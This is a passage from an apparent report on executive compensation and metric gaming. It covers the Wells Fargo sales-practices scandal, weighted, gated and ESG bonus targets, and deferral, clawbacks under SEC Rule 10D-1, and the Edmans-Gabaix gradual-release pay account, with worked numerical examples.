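In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, still defends its record. She argues that 5,300 dismissals over five years amount to less than one per branch per year, and that other banks had similar problems. Her figure counts only employees who were caught. She may be right about other banks, but the Wells Fargo investigations did not measure how common such misconduct was elsewhere.

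Surveys showing high satisfaction among customers and employees also reassured Stumpf. Some of the results were false, because staff replaced customers' telephone numbers to stop the bank from reaching people who might complain. One branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. Yet honest surveys could also have looked good, because serious harm to a few customers barely changes an average across all of them. The bank's later review flagged about 2% of accounts as possibly unauthorised, and many of their owners may not have known about them.

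### What the board heard

Newspaper reports in late 2013 about the Los Angeles branches alerted the directors, and from February 2014 management listed sales practices among the bank's main risks. By February 2015 management had lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. In May the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank, and the board's risk committee asked how many employees the division had dismissed.

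A draft of the reply said that about 1% of branch staff had lost their jobs for sales misconduct in each of 2013 and 2014. Managers and lawyers removed the figure during a conference call, and none of the participants the investigators interviewed could remember why. The directors thought, based on the emails, that it was most likely removed because Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had called it unreliable. Russ Anderson denies the regulator's allegations against her, including that she got information about dismissals deleted.

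The committee heard that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, so the figure was less than a tenth of the total for those two years. Directors left the meeting believing that the problem was mostly confined to Southern California. They did not learn until September 2016, from a settlement with regulators, that the overall total was about 5,300.

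Long before that meeting, it was hard to get information out of the division. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told the bank's chief risk officer that the goals were unrealistic. Tolstedt then told Stevens to stop talking to him. The chief risk officer had no authority to order changes, and the division's own risk officer reported to Tolstedt.

Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, so the directors' account lacks her side. The directors accept some blame for not demanding detailed plans and for not pressing Stumpf harder to replace her. In February 2016, several directors on the pay committee questioned whether Tolstedt should be paid like other senior executives, but the committee accepted Stumpf's advice that she should.

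### Penalties for the bank

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations by two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney. As many as 2.1 million accounts might have been unauthorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Wells Fargo (2017) raised the estimate to about 3.5 million the following August. The first review covered 93.5 million accounts opened over about four and a half years, and the second covered more than 165 million over nearly eight years. Both identified accounts by suspicious patterns of use, so the totals probably include some that customers had authorised.

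About 190,000 of the suspect accounts had incurred fees, and the bank refunded $6.1 million for them. Sums this small help explain why many managers saw the misconduct as almost victimless. These managers overlooked damage to credit scores and the misuse of personal information. Wells Fargo agreed to a separate $142 million settlement with customers.

In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to end federal criminal and civil investigations. The sum included $500 million for the SEC to distribute to investors, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal case if the bank met certain conditions for three years.

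A limit on growth may have cost more. In February 2018 a Federal Reserve order barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the assets it held at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. From then until early 2025, other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, while Wells Fargo's barely grew. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

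### Recoveries and cases against individuals

The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million of executives' pay, one of the largest such actions by any company. Wells Fargo (2017) gives these rounded figures for Stumpf, who resigned in October 2016, and for Tolstedt:

| | Unvested shares cancelled in 2016 | Further action in April 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | $41 million | $28 million from an earlier share award | $69 million |
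| Carrie Tolstedt | $19 million | $47 million of vested options | $67 million |

Only Stumpf's $28 million had already been paid. Tolstedt's options had vested, but she had not exercised them and had promised not to until the investigation ended. The board also cut the pay of eight other senior executives by a total of about $32 million. Stumpf's successor, Timothy Sloan, later sued the bank over pay it had withheld.

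Regulators and prosecutors then pursued individual executives. Stumpf paid the OCC $17.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from banking. He also paid the SEC $2.5 million over misleading statements to investors, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Hits Ex-Wells Fargo CEO Stumpf With $2.5M Fine* (2020). Tolstedt, the only executive to face criminal charges, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Banking Dive reports that a judge sentenced her in 2023 to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and that she too received a lifetime ban.

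Later cases ended with much smaller penalties. In January 2025 the OCC ordered two former audit executives to pay a total of $8.5 million and Russ Anderson to pay $10 million. All three appealed. The audit executives settled in April for $100,000 and $50,000 (OCC, 2025), and Russ Anderson settled later that year without paying anything. She sees this as proof that the case was weak, while the OCC maintains that its actions were justified. The settlements are weak evidence of who was right, because the OCC's leadership had changed since the original orders and some courts had become more sceptical of penalties that agencies impose through their own judges. In all, the OCC collected more than $43 million from former executives.

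### What replaced the quotas

Wells Fargo ended product sales goals in its branches on 1 October 2016. By January 2017 it had a new pay plan that raised base pay's share of total pay and tied bonuses to customer service, keeping customers and building long-term relationships. The bank also began emailing customers to confirm new accounts, planned 15,000 to 20,000 branch checks a year, and made the divisions' risk officers report to the chief risk officer.

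The improvement in account quality began while the bank still had quotas, so it cannot be credited to the new pay plan. The funding rate had been rising since 2013, and misconduct allegations had been falling since 2014. Wells Fargo also ended the quotas in all its branches at once, just as it was changing its leaders and controls, so comparing results before and after would not isolate the plan's effect. The Federal Reserve's 2026 decision does not test the plan either, because the order concerned governance and risk management.

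Some of the new measures also depend on contact information that employees had falsified before. Staff had changed telephone numbers to protect their customer-service scores, and the bank had recorded Wells Fargo email addresses for some customers. A confirmation email sent to one of those addresses would not reach the customer it was meant to protect.

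## Pay tied to several measures, including environmental and social targets

Wells Fargo replaced its sales quotas with several customer measures, and the NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy* recommends using multiple measures more generally. Boards often tie executIves' pay to several measures too, hoping that a manager who games one will lose on another. If a bonus depends on both profit and customer retention, a chief executive has less reason to lift this year's profit with price rises that drive customers away.

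Adding a second measure works only if gaming the first one lowers it. Cutting research, for example, might leave customer retention unchanged for years. Managers can also game the second measure. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) argues that any indicator a company adds becomes an objective in practice, because managers set targets for it, hold meetings about it and move resources when it changes.

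### Four ways to combine measures

A board that uses several measures must combine them into one amount of pay. It can add the scores using fixed weights. It can make one measure a gate, so that executives receive no bonus unless they reach a minimum on it. It can use a measure as a modifier, which raises or lowers the bonus set by other results. Or it can look at all the results and use its judgement.

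Take a mining company whose chief executive has a target bonus of $2 million. The board wants high profits and no more than ten serious injuries a year. It considers three formulas:

- **Weighted sum:** profit counts for 80% of the bonus and safety for 20%. An eleventh injury reduces the safety score to zero.
- **Gate:** the bonus depends only on profit, but an eleventh injury cancels it.
- **Modifier:** the bonus depends only on profit, but an eleventh injury reduces it by 10%.

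| Profit score | Injuries | Weighted sum | Gate | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 150% | 10 | $2.8 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 150% | 25 | $2.4 million | nothing | $2.7 million |
| 0% | 10 | $0.4 million | nothing | nothing |

Suppose the chief executive can raise the profit score from 100% to 150% by cutting maintenance, which would cause 15 more injuries. The weighted sum pays an extra $400,000 and the modifier an extra $700,000. Under the gate, the chief executive loses the whole $2 million.

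*Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (2024), which discusses scores for hospitals, proposes that a better score should always mean better results on the underlying measures. A weighted sum can't guarantee this, because a large enough gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. If the safety score in the example rose and fell by degrees, one extra point on profit would offset four lost points on safety.

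The gate also has a weakness, because the chief executive loses the whole bonus at the eleventh injury. When the profit score is 150%, that injury costs the chief executive $3 million under the gate and $400,000 under the weighted sum, so the gate creates a much stronger reason to hide it. The gate also gives no reward for reducing injuries below ten, and if the eleventh happens in March, the chief executive has no bonus left to lose for the rest of the year. A gate suits failures that the board won't accept at any profit, provided that someone outside the manager's control counts them.

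### One bank's scorecard

The best-known system for using several measures is the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. It combines financial results with measures of customers, operations and staff.

Meyer argues in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* that a company needs a scorecard of several measures because profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency are only weakly correlated across companies. If they rose and fell together, any one of them would do. But to set pay, the company has to reduce them to a single assessment of better or worse performance. People will game a formula, but if the company uses judgement instead, they won't understand how their results affect their pay.

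Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003) saw the second problem at an international retail bank. The bank gave supervisors a scorecard but let them decide how much each measure counted towards bonuses. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors ignored some of the measures, added others from outside the scorecard, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave more weight to financial measures. They did not give extra weight to measures that predicted later financial results, although identifying such measures is one of the main reasons to have a scorecard. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the system.

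This evidence comes from one bank, and its supervisors may have had good reasons for some of their choices. Judgement lets a company use information that no formula can include, but Kuang (2018) notes that favouritism and the limits of human attention can cancel this advantage. Attention is a real constraint if, as Meyer reports, companies commonly track 50 to 60 top-level measures rather than the six or so that Meyer would prefer.

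Companies may still benefit from measuring more than profit. *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) found that financial firms using a broader set of measures than firms with similar strategies had higher stock returns. But the balanced scorecard process had almost no association with economic performance. Well-run firms may also measure more, so the measures may not have caused the higher returns.

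Kaplan advised companies to use a scorecard for several months or even a year before linking it to pay. In later work, Gibbons and Kaplan describe scorecard measures as an aid to managers' judgement rather than as terms in a pay formula.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Using several measures may also help by reminding managers that none of them is the goal. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call acting as though a measure were the thing it represents "surrogation". A bank manager who surrogates stops asking whether customers trust the bank and asks only how many products they hold. The researchers attribute this to a common mental shortcut, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one.

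The researchers predicted that the error would be most common when pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less common when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. Because the researchers controlled how participants were paid, the experiments are better evidence of cause than a comparison of companies that chose their own pay plans. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, managers who had helped choose a strategy were also less prone to the error.

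Extra measures may reduce surrogation, which is an honest mistake, without stopping managers who understand the goal but game the measures to get the bonus. Much of the gaming described so far was deliberate. Fannie Mae's managers, for example, knew that postponing an expense did not make the company more valuable.

### Environmental and social targets in bonus plans

The largest recent experiment with extra measures ties pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as lower carbon emissions, fewer injuries or more women in senior jobs. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) found that the share of S&P 500 companies with such criteria in executive pay rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, put the share at 63% for the 2023 season of annual shareholder meetings. The two studies define the targets differently,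 so the figures show the growth only roughly. Every energy company in the index had at least one ESG target, compared with 46% of companies selling non-essential consumer goods.

ESG targets usually affect little of a chief executive's pay. Among companies that disclosed the weights, they made up an average of 15% of the annual bonus, or 2.5% of total target pay. At the recent S&P 500 median pay of $17.5 million, 2.5% is about $440,000. A typical chief executive would lose more than that from a 1% fall in the share price. Fewer than 10% of companies put ESG targets in their long-term plans, where the average weight was 6.8% of total pay.

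A target worth 2.5% of pay is therefore unlikely to outweigh a conflicting interest in the share price, unless the chief executive also faces the kind of pressure Wells Fargo's bankers faced.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024) describes two patterns. Large companies, especially in finance, often list many ESG measures but leave them to the board's discretion and give them little weight. Energy companies, utilities and manufacturers more often use binding measures with substantial weights, because saving energy or avoiding a regulator's fine also helps profits.

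### What outsiders can check

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined 97 of the largest American companies. Just over half used ESG measures in their chief executives' pay for 2020. The study checked whether each company disclosed a clear goal, the actual result, and enough context to tell whether the goal was hard to reach. Nine companies disclosed both goals and results for at least some measures, but only the energy company Exelon met all three conditions. Its measures were the length and frequency of power cuts, which an electricity company would probably track anyway.

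The chemical company Dow aimed for a workforce that was 28.4% women worldwide and 25% ethnic minorities in the United States, and it reported 28.1% and 25.1%. Dow did not give the percentages at the start of the year, so a reader could not tell how much progress it had made, if any. Of the 31 companies that mentioned diversity as a criterion, only five named a specific goal.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that precise goals would not solve the problem. A company affects its employees, customers, suppliers and neighbours in many ways, but it can measure only some of these effects. Employees, for example, care about fair treatment as well as pay and safety, but fair treatment is much harder to measure. As in the multitask model, rewarding what is measurable draws effort away from the rest.

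Managers can also meet a precise target without helping anyone. A company can cut its reported emissions by selling a polluting plant to a private buyer and continuing to buy the plant's output. It can raise average pay by outsourcing its lowest-paid jobs. If 1,000 employees earn $80,000 and 200 cleaners earn $30,000, the average is about $71,700. Moving the cleaners to a contractor raises the average to $80,000 without increasing anyone's pay.

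### How often executives meet the targets

Badawi and Bartlett compared results on ESG and financial targets in annual bonus plans.

| Result | ESG targets (247 companies) | Financial targets (479 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded every target | 39% | 42% |
| Met every target but did not exceed them all | 37% | 2% |
| Missed some targets | 21% | 33% |
| Missed every target | 2% | 22% |

76% of companies met or exceeded every ESG target, while 44% did so for every financial target. The difference comes from the second row of the table. Profit almost never exactly equals its target, but a board can easily declare that an executive has met a goal such as building a more inclusive culture. Part of the gap may reflect how boards word their goals. But even if more exact measurement had shown that half of the companies in that row narrowly missed a target, about 58% would still have met every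 ESG target. Another 57 companies had ESG targets in their bonus plans but did not disclose enough to classify the results, and companies may be more willing to publish successes than failures.

At Microsoft, 10% of Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus for the 2022 financial year depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board judged that he had greatly exceeded expectations and paid 165% of that part, about $1.24 million. It cited increases in the shares of Asian, Hispanic and Black employees, each of one percentage point or less. The next year it paid 110%, partly for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect".

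Executives missed targets more often when outsiders could check the numbers. Of the 59 companies that reported missing at least one ESG target, 30 missed a safety target. American companies must report workplace injuries to a federal regulator under standard definitions, which leaves less room for a generous assessment. The oil producer EOG Resources, for example, beat its goals for methane, other greenhouse gases and oil spills but missed its goal for injuries.

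Badawi and Bartlett conclude that weak oversight explains the high success rate better than outstanding performance does. Companies that met all their ESG targets received more shareholder votes against their pay plans, and their scores from three ESG rating agencies were no better than their earlier scores and industry would predict. Neither test is strong, since shareholders vote on the whole pay plan, not just its ESG targets, and rating agencies often disagree about the same company. Two common signs of a powerful chief executive, voting power and legal defences against shareholders, were not clearly linked to meeting the targets. The contrast with safety is more persuasive because it follows directly from how easily outsiders can check the result.

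### Do the targets change what companies do?

*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) used data on 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries. According to *Feet to the Fire*, from the Stanford Closer Look Series, companies that linked pay to climate goals later reduced their emissions, with no detectable effect on operating performance or the share price. Flammer, Hong and Minor, however, found that companies' long-term value rose along with their environmental and social performance.

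Both studies follow companies that chose to adopt the targets. A company that has already decided to close its coal plants can safely promise its chief executive a bonus for lower emissions, though emissions would have fallen anyway. Following the same company over time rules out permanent differences between companies as an explanation, but not a change of plan that led to both the target and the cuts. To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would need to study companies that adopted targets for reasons unrelated to their plans.

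In Badawi and Bartlett's data, companies with ESG targets later scored about two points higher than similar companies without them on two of the three agencies' ratings. But among companies with targets, those that met them all did no better than the others. The higher ratings may therefore come more from other differences between the companies than from the targets themselves.

How explicitly a board writes the target also seems to matter. *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, Schmid and Wang, 2024) compares explicit targets with looser, implicit ones. For results that companies can measure precisely, such as emissions, explicit targets were associated with better performance and implicit ones made no difference. For results that are hard to measure, such as community engagement, implicit targets were effective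 and sometimes did better than explicit ones. This complicates the case against discretion, because a vague target is not always a way to overpay the executive. It also fits the multitask model's argument against formulas when results are hard to measure.

Adding ESG targets can also weaken the other incentives in a plan. Researchers writing in ProMarket found that executives' pay depended less on financial results after companies added ESG measures. Profits and stock returns did not change in the short term. A board that wants the new targets to supplement the financial ones therefore has to check the whole plan, especially if it adds several at once.

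### The dispute over ESG pay

Bebchuk and Tallarita think ESG pay mainly benefits executives. Employees and local communities have no vote on a company's pay plan, so they can't punish a board that sets easy goals on their behalf. An executive who answers to both shareholders and the wider public can also excuse failing one by citing duties to the other. In CoBS Insights' *Where ESG Doesn't Pay Off* (2023), the finance scholar Pierre Chaigneau accepts that ESG information is useful to investors but sees little general need to build it into pay.

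Ira Kay, a founder of the consultancy Pay Governance, responds in the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans* that companies have to consider employees, customers and communities to survive and succeed. On this view, ESG targets cover sources of value that don't show up in this year's profit. Kay's firm earns money by designing pay plans, which is a reason for caution but doesn't refute his argument.

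Kay and two colleagues also reported in 2022 that executives were slightly less successful at meeting ESG goals than financial ones, though Badawi and Bartlett later found the opposite. If Kay's result were right, shifting part of a bonus to ESG goals without raising the maximum would reduce pay. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that the maximum may rise, because a larger one looks more acceptable when part of it rewards good causes.

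Large companies' plans often include vague goals that the board assesses itself, and critics have the better case against these. Safety and emissions targets are easier to defend because the company can use a standard definition and an outsider can check the result. Even for these targets, the best evidence shows association, not causation, and a company can still improve its figures by selling a plant.

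### The retreat and the next targets

Investors' enthusiasm for ESG had begun to fade by 2024. In July of that year the *Financial Times* reported that companies were dropping diversity targets from bonus plans under pressure from conservatives. In June 2025, Badawi and Bartlett (2025) told a conference that ESG-based pay "is (was?) pervasive" among large American companies.

The retreat from these targets could help researchers test whether tying pay to them affects results. Companies that drop a target because of political pressure may not have changed their plans for hiring or emissions. If their results then worsen relative to similar companies that kept the target, the pay link probably had an effect. The comparison would be less useful for diversity, because the same pressure could lead a company to drop both the target and the policy behind it.

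Boards that set targets for adopting artificial intelligence would face the same choice between easily counted measures and valuable results. A board could reward the share of employees who use an AI tool each week, but managers could reach that target by telling everyone to log in. A target for money saved would be closer to what the owners want, though managers might credit AI with savings that came from elsewhere. If Michaely and colleagues' findings apply here, a board would do better to judge the results as a whole than to pay for the number of users.

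## Deferral and clawbacks

If a board cannot find a performance measure that is safe from gaming, it can still make it harder for managers to keep the money they gain that way. The simplest method is to delay payment. A false sale or a neglected factory usually shows up in later results, and the board can then withhold any money it has not yet paid.

Deferral means paying an award years after the manager earned it. If a problem comes to light in the meantime, the company can cancel what it has not yet paid, which is called malus. A clawback recovers pay that the manager has already received.

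Suppose a chief executive earns a bonus of $2 million for 2026. The company pays $800,000 in early 2027 and $400,000 in each of the next three years. If it discovers in late 2027 that the 2026 profit was false, it can cancel the remaining $1.2 million, but it needs a clawback to recover the first $800,000.

Malus is easier to enforce than a clawback because the company still has the money, and the manager has to sue to get it. With a clawback, the company has to pursue a manager who may have spent the money or moved abroad. Most of what Wells Fargo's board took from John Stumpf and Carrie Tolstedt was pay they had not yet received.

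### Why returning the money may not deter

The chief executive in the invented bonus plan can gain $1 million by recording a false sale that lifts earnings from $4.47 to $4.50 a share. The table uses Dyck and colleagues' estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and leaves out fines, prison and lost reputation.

| What happens on discovery | Result if nobody notices | Result if someone notices | Average result |
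|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | gain of $1 million | gain of $1 million | gain of $1 million |
| The chief executive returns the $1 million | gain of $1 million | no gain or loss | gain of $667,000 |
| The company also cancels $3 million of deferred pay | gain of $1 million | loss of $3 million | loss of $333,000 |

A clawback that takes back only the excess pay leaves cheating profitable on average unless discovery is certain. If the chance of discovery is p, a manager who is caught must also lose at least (1 − p)/p times the gain to remove that profit. That is twice the gain when p is one third, and nine times the gain when p is one tenth. The company can impose this extra loss by cancelling deferred pay, but only if it is allowed to cancel more than the excess.

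Deferral also works only if the manipulation is discovered before the pay is released. Fannie Mae's regulator published its first findings in 2004, more than five years after the company paid the maximum bonuses for 1998. Under a three-year deferral, executives would have received the money long before then.

### The American rules

Section 304 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 was the first clawback in federal law, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers to repay the company when misconduct leads to a restatement, even if the misconduct was not their own. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the company's fraud. Only the SEC can enforce Section 304, so shareholders can't use it if the agency does not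 act.

Congress went further in Section 954 of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which told the SEC to make listed companies recover pay themselves. The SEC proposed a rule in 2015 and adopted it, as Rule 10D-1, in October 2022. It covers pay received from 2 October 2023, and companies had until 1 December 2023 to adopt a policy, according to the Daily Journal. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) sets out how the new rule differs from Section 304:

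| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct | Any restatement that accounting rules require because of a material error |
| Who repays | Chief executive and finance chief | All current and former executive officers |
| Period | 12 months after the company first published the false accounts | The three financial years before the company had to restate |
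| Amount | Bonuses and other incentive or equity pay, plus profits from selling the company's shares | The excess over what the corrected accounts would have paid |
| Who enforces it | The SEC | The company, which can otherwise lose its stock exchange listing |

Rule 10D-1 applies regardless of fault, on the premise that executives should not keep money they would not have received if the accounts had been right. Suppose the chief executive in the invented plan receives $2.4 million for earnings of $5.10 a share, and the company later corrects the figure to $4.60. The correct bonus was $1.2 million, so the chief executive owes the other $1.2 million, before tax. The company may not reimburse the chief executive or pay for insurance against the loss. If the corrected figure had been above $5.10, the rule would not have required the company to pay anything extra.

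The rule covers two kinds of restatement. In a "Big R" restatement, the company reissues old accounts because they contained a material error. A "little r" restatement corrects errors that were too small to matter in any one year but have built up. In the SEC's example, a company misstates an expense by $20 a year for five years. Correcting the whole $100 in the fifth year would distort that year's profit, because $80 belongs to earlier years. The company therefore revises the earlier years.

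The SEC's 2015 proposal left out little r restatements. By 2020 they made up about 76% of all restatements, and one study found that companies with clawback policies were more likely than others to classify their errors this way. The final rule covers them, which removed one reason to play down an error. A company can still avoid the rule by deciding that an error is too small to require any restatement, though its auditor would have to accept that judgement.

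Pay tied to the share price is harder to recalculate, because the company has to estimate what the price would have been without the error. The usual method is an event study, which measures how far the shares fell when investors learned of the error, after allowing for market movements. One law firm told the SEC that such a study could cost $100,000 to $200,000. Executives might also release good news on the same day to limit the fall, so that the error seems less important and they owe less.

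### What the rule leaves out

Several groups asked the SEC to make Rule 10D-1 cover misconduct that does not lead to a restatement, but the rule does not cover it. Wells Fargo's fake accounts led to no restatement, so the rule would not have required its board to recover any pay. The rule also does not cover real earnings management. When a chief executive cuts research to reach a bonus target, the accounts correctly report the lower spending, so there is nothing to restate.

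The rule also covers only pay tied to financial results, the share price or shareholder return. Shares and options that vest with time alone are exempt, even if false accounts raised the price at which the manager sold them. These awards make up about 40% of chief executives' long-term pay at large companies.

Companies may adopt broader policies than the rule requires, but many voluntary policies that predated it were narrower. In one study of 98 companies that had both a clawback policy and misstated accounts, 52 required fraud or misconduct by the employee before they could recover pay. In a sample of S&P 500 companies, only 13% of policies applied to former executives.

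### Recoveries since December 2023

Companies must now tick a box on the front of their annual report if it corrects an error in earlier accounts, and a second box if the correction required them to check whether executives owed money. The researcher Olga Usvyatsky has counted these disclosures. The table combines the yearly totals in the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) with the latest figures in Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026).

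| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that corrected an error | 289 | 235 | 142 |
| Companies that reported checking executives' pay | 53 | 90 | 57 |
| Companies that disclosed a clawback | 2 | 8 | 4 |

There were 14 clawbacks for 666 corrections, or about 2%. When they filed their reports in the first half of 2026, four more companies were still working out whether executives owed anything.

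Many corrections would not lead to a clawback even if every company followed the rule. The error may not affect the measures in the bonus plan, or the company may have missed its targets anyway. Some errors found in early 2024 also concerned years before the rule applied.

The second row is harder to explain. According to Cooley's *Form 10-K*, a company must check executives' pay after every restatement that is not voluntary, even if the check takes very little work. Yet only 38% of the companies that corrected errors in 2025 reported such a check. The gap surprised Ervine, who suggests that voluntary restatements may be more common than expected. Some companies may also have misunderstood or ignored the rule.

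The best-known recovery so far is at the department-store chain Macy's, where an employee hid more than $150 million of delivery costs over almost three years. Macy's had based 40% of its executives' 2023 annual bonus on revenue and 40% on a measure of profit (Dunshee, 2025, *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks*). The hidden costs did not affect revenue, but they inflated the profit measure by about $81 million, according to Fortune (2025). *Macy's claws back over $600K in exec bonuses* (Yahoo! Finance) reports that correcting the figure lowered the payout from 60.47% of target to 51.59%. Executives had therefore received about 17% too much.

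Macy's executives had to repay $609,613, and in April 2025 they still owed $352,093 of it. Macy's commissioned an event study for its performance shares, which depended partly on shareholder return, and the board concluded that executives owed nothing on those shares.

The Macy's case also shows how little the rule punishes. David Swartz, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Retail Dive that the recovery "isn't exactly a penalty" because it only collected overpayments. The executives had to repay whether or not they knew about the hidden costs. The rule did not apply to the employee who hid them, because it covers only executive officers. It may still affect executives who do not cheat, since they now lose money if they fail to notice someone else's cheating.

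### Do clawbacks reduce misreporting?

Most of the evidence comes from companies that adopted clawbacks before they had to. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2012) found that these companies restated their accounts less often afterwards. Investors reacted more strongly to their earnings announcements, which suggests investors trusted the figures more. Auditors charged them lower fees and were less likely to report serious weaknesses in their financial controls. Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin (2013) also found fewer restatements, and found that fewer companies just met or beat earnings benchmarks.

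These companies chose to adopt a clawback, and whatever led them to could have improved their accounts anyway. A board might hire a stricter finance chief and add a clawback at the same time, or adopt one after an embarrassing restatement. Suppose 5% of companies restate in a typical year, and 100 companies adopt clawbacks in the year after a restatement. About five of them will restate again the next year, so restatements in the group will fall by 95% even if the clawbacks did nothing.

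Fewer restatements could also mean that executives admit fewer errors. Under a clawback, an executive who agrees to a restatement may have to repay part of a bonus. In an experiment by Jonathan Pyzoha (2015), financial executives were less likely to accept an auditor's proposed restatement when more of their pay was at stake, though a strong auditor reduced the effect. The reactions of investors and auditors in Chan and colleagues' study suggest that this is not the whole explanation. If executives had simply hidden more errors, investors would have had no reason to trust the accounts more, unless the clawback had misled them.

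In a second study, from 2015, Chan and colleagues found that after companies adopted clawbacks, their managers relied less on accruals to manage earnings and more on business decisions, such as cutting research. Total earnings management did not fall. The multitask model predicts this shift when a penalty applies to only one way of raising the measure. Profits and share prices improved, but the improvement reversed after three years. Shareholders may be worse off, since cutting research can cost a company more than an optimistic estimate does.

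Michael Erkens, Ying Gan and Burcin Yurtoglu (2018) rated the strictness of clawback policies. Companies with strong policies had better financial reporting, and the benefits were smaller with weak policies. This is consistent with clawbacks deterring poor reporting, though well-run companies may also choose stronger policies. In another study, only 43 of 1,123 companies with voluntary policies had one comparable to the SEC's 2015 proposal, so findings about typical voluntary clawbacks may not apply to mandatory ones.

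Share prices offer a test that depends less on companies' choices, because the proposed rule affected all listed companies at once. When the SEC published the proposal in July 2015, shares in companies without a clawback rose by about 0.6% relative to those that already had one. Investors apparently expected the rule to help. The best way to find out whether it did would be to compare companies that had to tighten their policies in 2023 with companies whose policies already met the new standard.

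### Timothy Sloan's cancelled pay

Timothy Sloan, Stumpf's successor at Wells Fargo, left the bank in 2019. In March 2020 the bank disclosed that it had cancelled a $15 million stock award it had given him a year earlier. Sloan sued in a California court in December 2023, seeking more than $34 million in cancelled stock and an unpaid bonus, as Wiessner (2023) reported for Reuters.

Sloan's lawyers argued that the bank had used him as a scapegoat. They wrote that he was not responsible for the sales abuses and that nobody at the bank had documented any criticism of his performance before he retired, according to Banking Dive. Wells Fargo replied that it based pay decisions on performance. Its shares had risen about 8.3% under Sloan, while an index of bank shares rose 29%, according to Fortune (2023). The court ruled for the bank in October 2026 (Law360, *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay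 Lawsuit*).

Neither federal clawback would have helped Wells Fargo here, because the bank did not restate its accounts. It kept the money throughout the dispute, which ended more than seven years after Sloan left. If it had already paid him, it would have had to sue to get the money back.

A board's freedom to cancel deferred pay can make that pay less attractive. A manager who thinks a future board might cancel an award to satisfy politicians or the press will value it at less than its face amount, even if the manager does not intend to cheat.

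### An account that pays out gradually

Clawbacks and malus both require someone to decide that something went wrong. Alex Edmans, Xavier Gabaix, Tomasz Sadzik and Yuliy Sannikov (2012), in *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, proposed a design that relies on the share price instead. The company puts the chief executive's pay into an account held partly in the company's shares and partly in cash. The chief executive can withdraw the money only gradually, over a period that continues after they leave the company.

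The company keeps the proportion of shares in the account at the level needed to motivate the manager. Suppose the account holds $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, and the share price halves. The shares are now worth $3 million, or 43% of the remaining $7 million. To restore the original 60%, the company uses $1.2 million of the account's cash to buy more shares, so the manager pays for them. By contrast, a manager with ordinary options might have little left to gain after such a fall, and some boards have responded by lowering the strike price, which rewards failure.

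The gradual release discourages managers from raising the share price at the company's expense. Suppose a chief executive leaves with $6 million of shares in the account, which releases them in five equal yearly instalments, the first immediately. Cutting research before leaving can raise the share price by 10% until investors notice the damage. The price then settles 10% below what it would have been without the cuts.

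| Instalments released before investors notice | Effect on the chief executive |
|---|---|
| All five | gain of $600,000 |
| Three | gain of $120,000 |
| Two | loss of $120,000 |
| One | loss of $360,000 |

The account must therefore last much longer than the damage takes to appear. Nobody has to prove misconduct, and unlike clawbacks, the design also covers lawful decisions that harm the company. It responds directly to the evidence that managers cut investment and release good news when their shares vest.

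But the account works only if the share price eventually reflects the damage. It also leaves former chief executives exposed to their successors' mistakes. And a manager can undo the incentive by privately betting against the company's shares, so the company has to prohibit and detect such bets.

The oil company ExxonMobil has used a simpler version for years. Half of its executives' shares vest after five years and half after ten, and retirement does not bring the dates forward.

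### What waiting costs

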